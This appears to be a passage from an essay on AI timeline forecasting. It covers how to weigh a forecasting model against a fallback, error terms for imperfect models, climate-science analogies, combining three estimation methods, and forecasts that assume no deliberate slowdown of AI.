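The weight on the model can't be higher than about 0.86, because above that the fallback probability for 2030 would have to be negative. Anyone who makes Halstead's adjustment for this reason therefore accepts at least a one in seven chance that the model is unsound. Below that limit, one can't tell from the adjusted figures whether Halstead trusted the model a lot and had a low fallback, or trusted it less and had a fallback close to the model.

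Halstead did build mixtures into the simulation for a later stage, from the automated coder to AI that is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work. He suspected that real research has steps that must happen one after another and that the model lacks, so he gave each simulated run a 25% chance of having to last at least six months. A run that took two months in the model thus had a 25% chance of becoming six months. The model also leaves out AI's help with making chips, which could shorten long runs, so he gave each run a maximum length, equally likely to be two years, five years, ten years or unlimited.

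### How much weight the model deserves

Ord and colleagues suggest splitting the probability that an argument is sound into three parts: whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model applies it adequately, and whether the calculations are correct. For a timeline model, the theory might be that AI takes over more research as effective compute grows, and the model would be one set of equations for this. If the three parts have probabilities of 95%, 85% and 97%, the argument has about a 78% chance of being sound.

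Mistakes in calculation are common. Ord and colleagues cite audits that found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets in real use, and a study that found flaws in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of articles from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. But many mistakes are small, and Ord and colleagues count a theory or model as adequate if its predictions are precise enough for the purpose. The coding error in the April 2025 time-horizon model moved its median by nine months, which is serious for someone preparing for 2027 but not for someone planning for the 2040s.

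The weight should change as evidence arrives. In November 2026, AI's measured effect on progress at Anthropic was one to which the AI Futures Project's August distributions had given less than a 4% chance. Suppose a forecaster had put a weight of 0.8 on the model, that the model gave this result 4%, and that the fallback gave it 10%. By Bayes' rule, the new weight on the model is

0.8 × 0.04 / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.10) = 0.62.

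If the fallback had given the result a probability of only 1%, the weight on the model would have risen to 0.94, because the model would have given the result a higher probability than the fallback did. The group instead kept the simulated runs that matched the measurement. That updates the model's parameters but leaves open whether the model now deserves less trust.

### Where a fallback comes from

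Ord and colleagues consider the fallback probability generally even harder to estimate than the chance of a flaw. In their example, its exact value hardly affects the conclusion that the report's figure of one in a billion is too low, because practically any fallback would be higher. When a model gives 70%, the fallback could raise or lower the forecast. Forecasters who think the model has missed ways for AI to speed up research could have a fallback above 70%, and the mixture would then make their date earlier.

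One possible way to estimate how much to allow for what a model leaves out is reference-class forecasting, which Bent Flyvbjerg, a researcher on large projects, developed for planners. The planner finds a group of similar past projects, looks at how they turned out, and places the new project in that distribution. Suppose half of all comparable railways cost at least 40% more than planned. A city that wants an even chance of staying within its budget would add 40% to its estimate, even if its engineers see no problem with the new line. The method allows for causes that nobody has named, because past overruns already include their effects.

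There is no obvious group of past cases to compare the automated coder with. Laplace's rule, which uses only the length of the wait so far, shows how much the choice of group matters. If something has not happened in *n* years, the rule puts the chance that it happens within the next *m* years at m/(n + 1 + m). The table applies the rule from August 2026 with three starting points for the wait, then mixes each result with Halstead's model, giving the model a weight of 0.8.

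| Start of the count | Fallback for 2030 | Fallback for 2035 | Mixture for 2030 | Mixture for 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956, when AI research began | 5% | 11% | 57% | 74% |
| 2012, when neural networks began to dominate image recognition | 18% | 36% | 60% | 79% |
| 2019, when METR's time-horizon data begin | 30% | 51% | 62% | 82% |

Starting the count in 2012 nearly reproduces Halstead's adjusted figures. But there is no strong reason to prefer 2012, and the rule leaves out AI progress since then. Even if the model's equations were wrong, recent rapid progress would still be evidence for shorter timelines, so a fallback probability based on the time since 1956 is probably too low.

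In the table, the fallback for 2030 varies sixfold, but the mixture varies by only five percentage points because the fallback has only a fifth of the weight. The mixture is much more sensitive to the fallback when the model's forecast is extreme. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied ten steps to get a 0.4% chance of transformative AI by 2043. Suppose a reader accepts all their estimates but gives their argument a 10% chance of being unsound, and would put the probability at 20% if it were. The reader's mixture is then 2.4%, six times the original forecast, and more than four-fifths of it comes from the fallback.

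### A term for the model's error

The mixture treats a model as either sound or unsound. Statisticians who work with computer simulations more often assume that every model is somewhat wrong and try to estimate by how much. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed a method for this and tried it on data from a release of radioactive material at Tomsk in Russia. In its simplest form, the method assumes that

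observation = model(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise.

Here x stands for the conditions, such as the place or the date, and θ for the model's parameters. The discrepancy δ(x) is the error that remains when the parameters have their best values. Its shape is unknown, so the statistician treats it as a smooth curve and estimates it together with the parameters.

O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, illustrates the problem with an imaginary machine that turns effort into work. The model is a straight line, y = βx, where β is the machine's efficiency. The real machine loses some effort to friction and produces 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x), so its true efficiency, without friction, is 0.65. Fitting the line to unlimited data for efforts between 0.1 and 4 gives 0.565. The estimate was 0.562 with a standard deviation of 0.029 from 11 observations, and 0.571 with a standard deviation of 0.012 from 91,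 so the extra data reduced the uncertainty while the estimate stayed well below 0.65.

The table compares the machine's real output with what the line predicts at both values of β.

| Effort | Real output | Line with the fitted 0.565 | Line with the true 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 2.17 | 2.26 | 2.60 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 3.39 | 3.90 |
| 20 | 6.50 | 11.30 | 13.00 |

At high efforts, the model predicts worse with the true efficiency than with the incorrect fitted value, because the fitted value partly made up for the missing friction. Similarly, if a parameter's value in a timeline model happens to offset an omitted factor, replacing that value with an accurate measurement can move the forecast further from the truth.

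Adding the discrepancy term fixed the predictions at an effort of 1.5, and they improved further with more data. At an effort of 6, more data between 0 and 4 did not help. Far from the data, the method cannot estimate the error and falls back on the uncorrected model. A forecast of the automated coder lies well outside the range of observed data, where the term helps least.

A modeller also can't use the term to tell a wrong parameter from a wrong structure, because for any value of β, some curve δ(x) makes the sum fit the observations perfectly. According to *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026), statisticians can separate the two only by making assumptions about the form of the error, and those assumptions may keep affecting the result however much data there is. For example, a modeller could fit METR's measurement at Anthropic equally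 well by changing the parameter for AI's role in research or by adding an error term for catching up with competitors.

It helps to know something about the model's error beforehand. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) studied the same machine and found its true efficiency only when they used realistic assumptions about that error. For example, an engineer knows that friction causes no loss when the machine is idle and causes more loss as the effort increases.

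Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, report more success outside the range of the data. Their method separates the error that would remain with the true parameter values from the error caused by using wrong ones. It predicted more accurately than earlier methods how mirrors in chip-making machines behave at temperatures far above those in the data. The separation requires them to fix the average remaining error over some chosen conditions, and they set it to zero when they have no other information. An engineer may have good grounds for this assumption, but a timeline modeller who made it would be assuming an answer to the question of how much the model leaves out.

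The other difficulty is a lack of data. The *Discussion* in the documentation for mogp-emulator, a statistical software package, gives an example with three unknown quantities and describes estimates from 11 observations as likely to be imprecise without good prior information. METR's series also had 11 data points when titotal fitted curves to it, but those were time horizons, and nobody has any observations of how far a model's predicted date for the automated coder was from the actual date.

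A modeller could still use an error term for quantities that people can measure every few months. In the coding-uplift calculation, suppose that forecasts for three months ahead had typically been wrong by half a doubling. The calculation covers 21 months, or seven such periods. If the errors are independent, the typical error at the end is 0.5 × √7, or 1.3 doublings, which is equivalent to between six and seven months. If they all go in the same direction, it is 3.5 doublings, or about 17 months. Measured errors like these would be a better basis for the width of the forecast than a guess, but they would cover only errors in the growth of uplift, not the possibility that a company with an uplift of 20 still needs its engineers.

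### Model-land

Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, call the imaginary world in which a model's assumptions hold "model-land". Forecasters are still in model-land if they run a simulation thousands of times and treat the share of runs with a given outcome as its real probability, because they are implicitly assuming that the model's structure is perfect. Thompson and Smith call an important event that the model cannot produce a "Big Surprise", and its probability in model-land is always zero. Their example is economic models without a financial sector, which may well have ruled out a banking collapse like that of 2007 and 2008.

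They describe two ways to allow for what a model leaves out. One is to test the model repeatedly on new cases, as weather forecasters do every day. If nobody can test a forecast in time, as with the temperature in 2100, experts have to judge how far the model can be trusted and publish that judgement with the forecast. Forecasts of coding uplift three months ahead can be tested, but the date of the automated coder requires expert judgement.

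Climate scientists have a standard way to allow for what their models leave out, which is to give a range of model results a lower probability than the share of results it contains. The 2013 *Summary for Policymakers* from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, gives temperature ranges that contain the middle 90% of the models' results. But it calls these ranges only "likely", which the IPCC defines as a probability of at least 66%. For the highest emissions path, the range for the end of the century was 2.6 to 4.8 °C above the average for 1986 to 2005. If that range has a 66% chance of containing the true value and the distribution is bell-shaped, a 90% range would be about 1.7 times as wide, or about 1.8 to 5.6 °C.

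The same discount would greatly change a forecast of the automated coder. Kokotajlo's 80% interval of August 2026 ended in April 2030. Making it 1.7 times as wide, on a logarithmic scale of waiting times, moves the end to the middle of 2034. The number 1.7 is supported only in climate science, and AI timeline models have been tested far less than climate models, which would justify a larger discount. But Kokotajlo's adjustment made his forecast slightly more confident than the model's.

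Under the mixture formula, the IPCC's judgement implies at least a one in four chance that the models are unsound, because even a fallback that gave the range no probability would need that much weight to reduce 90% to 66%. The IPCC did not say what would happen if the models were unsound, so it did not have to invent a fallback. Readers therefore know how often to expect a result outside the range, but not whether it would be warmer or cooler.

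The IPCC made its sea level projection more informative by naming one thing it left out. It said that only a collapse of certain parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could raise the sea substantially above the likely range this century, and it expected such a collapse to add no more than several tenths of a metre. A timeline forecast could do the same by giving a separate distribution of dates for the case in which Taiwan is invaded.

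Experts chose the discount by judgement, and Thompson and Smith point out that those experts had worked on the models and simulations behind the ranges. In its next assessment, the IPCC relied less on the raw spread of the models. It constrained them with observations, which narrowed the ranges, and combined the results with those of simpler models. Climate scientists could do this because they have a long record of measured temperatures to compare with the simulations. Thompson and Smith also argue against responding to every surprise by adding the missing mechanism. The AI Futures Project made such an addition in August 2026, for the time needed to retrain AI systems. Such a correction may be right, but it doesn't allow for the next omission, and extra detail can make a model less accurate.

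### Three methods in one forecast

Forecasters can also allow for a model's faults by using several models. Ord and colleagues point out that a second argument for the same conclusion reduces the remaining doubt if it is independent of the first. If three methods each have a 20% chance of being unsound, and their flaws are independent, the chance that all three are unsound is 0.8%.

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues combined three methods to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs. The methods were based on time horizons, coding uplift and the leading AI company's revenue.

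The simple version of the uplift method is the hand calculation that put the automated coder in May 2028. It used a doubling time of 5 months, which was a compromise. Anthropic's staff estimated their uplift at 1.25 in one survey and at 4 in another seven months later. The excess over 1 grew from 0.25 to 3, which is about 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. The newest AI model in that period was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, and correcting for this gave about 3.5 months per doubling. At the uncorrected rate, the automated coder would arrive in the spring of 2027.

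Staff may well overestimate how much AI helps them, but exaggerating by a constant factor doesn't affect the doubling time. If they always report twice the real excess, the real excess grew from 0.125 to 1.5, still a factor of 12. The growth would look too fast only if the factor by which they exaggerate increased between the surveys.

For the revenue method, the group found that the leading company's annual revenue had risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, but the forecasters expected growth to slow and used a factor of 5 to 7 a year. They guessed how much revenue a company would have when it reached the milestone. If revenue grows sixfold a year, it reaches 10 times today's level in 15 months and 30 times in 23. The forecasters acknowledged that revenue also depends on other things, such as the share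 of its computing power that a company uses to serve customers.

Each forecaster gives the methods weights, and the combined probability is the weighted average:

P(by a date) = w₁ × P₁ + w₂ × P₂ + w₃ × P₃.

If the methods give probabilities of 80%, 70% and 55% for some date, and their weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the weighted average is 72%. The group gives uplift the most weight because it is clearer what level of uplift an automated coder implies than what time horizon or level of revenue it implies. Time horizons are easier to measure than uplift, and they reflect coding ability more directly than revenue does.

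### What agreement between methods is worth

Kokotajlo guessed the inputs to all three of his methods, and the methods also share part of their structure, so their similar dates are not the independent results he described. Each method sets only the amount of effective compute that an automated coder needs. The rest of the AI Futures Model, including how fast effective compute grows and how much AI speeds up that growth, is the same for all three. If chip production stalls, all three dates will be too early. Suppose each method has a 20% chance of being unsound, and 15 of those 20 percentage points come from the shared part. The chance that all three are unsound is then about 15%, almost twenty times what it would be if the methods were independent.

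Agreement between methods is evidence for the model only if they would have been less likely to agree if the model were wrong. Suppose the forecaster starts with a weight of 0.8 on the model and thinks the methods had a 60% chance of agreeing if the model is sound. If three separate teams had chosen the inputs, the chance of agreement under a wrong model might be only 10%, and the weight would rise to 0.96. When one person with a general sense of how close the milestone is chooses all the inputs, the methods may agree half the time even if the model is wrong, and the weight rises only to 0.83. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident, which fits the second case better than his description of the results as independent does.

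The group's forecasts suggest that who makes the forecast matters more than which method they use. Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland all used the same three methods, yet their adjusted medians ranged from November 2027 to January 2030, a gap of 26 months. Some of that gap comes from adjustments they made afterwards, but much of it must come from the inputs, which each chose separately.

The pace of events relative to *AI 2027* implied a date between mid-2027 and early 2028, which Kokotajlo saw as further agreement. This check draws on observed events, so it is more useful than another set of guesses. But the scenario's dates came from Kokotajlo's own median when he helped write it, so the check isn't fully independent of his views either.

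More generally, Thompson and Smith see no clear reason why the spread of results from several imperfect models should match the real uncertainty. A weighted average becomes wider only where the methods' results differ, so it won't widen to allow for a factor that all the methods leave out.

### Forecasts that assume nobody slows AI down

A forecaster can also deal with an omitted factor by making a narrower claim. The AI Futures Project, for example, assumes that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so its model doesn't need a term for deliberate slowdowns. The group considered this more informative than guessing how likely various degrees of slowdown are.

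A forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown is useful to a government deciding whether to slow AI down, because it needs to know what would happen if it did not. A forecast that includes the chance of a slowdown partly depends on the decision it is supposed to inform. The forecasting group also publishes proposals for pacing AI development, so an unconditional forecast would have to include a guess about whether governments will take the group's advice.

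Someone who just wants to know when the automated coder will arrive has to add the missing part:

P(arrival) = P(arrival | no slowdown) × P(no slowdown) + P(arrival | slowdown) × P(slowdown).

This calculation can give the wrong answer because faster progress makes a slowdown more likely, as the pauses of 2026 showed. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. If nobody intervenes, the automated coder has a 90% chance of arriving by 2030 when progress is fast and a 30% chance when it is slow, which averages to Halstead's 60%. Suppose also that governments slow AI down in 60% of the fast cases and 10% of the slow ones, and that a slowdown always delays the milestone past 2030. The chance of no slowdown is then 65%, and a reader who multiplies it by the published 60% gets 39%. The correct answer is 31.5%, because progress is slow in most of the cases where nobody intervenes,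 and the automated coder arrives by 2030 in only 48% of those cases.

The published 60% is therefore an estimate for a world in which nobody is allowed to slow AI down. This matches the group's simulations, none of which contains a slowdown, however fast progress becomes. The figure is too high as a forecast based on seeing that nobody has slowed AI down. Forecasters could prevent the confusion by saying which of these two conditions they mean.

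The condition also needs a precise definition. Taken literally, "as fast as is technically feasible" stopped being true in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training for a few weeks. Nobody would discard the forecasts over such a short pause, but a six-month pause at every leading company would be harder to classify. So would a war that cut off the supply of chips, because it would delay AI without anyone intending to. Unless forecasters settle such cases beforehand, they can excuse almost any missed date by pointing to something that held AI back. The condition also doesn't account for anything technical that a model omits, including the possible shortage of training data.

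A forecast made under a single condition doesn't show how a slowdown would change the date. The IPCC gives a separate temperature range for each of four emissions paths, so readers can compare them and judge which path is likely. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Model has explicitly simulated the leading company's training runs, which the group says lets it predict the effect of policies that reduce the computing power available for AI. The group could therefore publish separate distributions of dates for unrestricted development, a one-year pause and a limit on computing power. Readers would still have to estimate the probability of each policy, but not its effect on the date.
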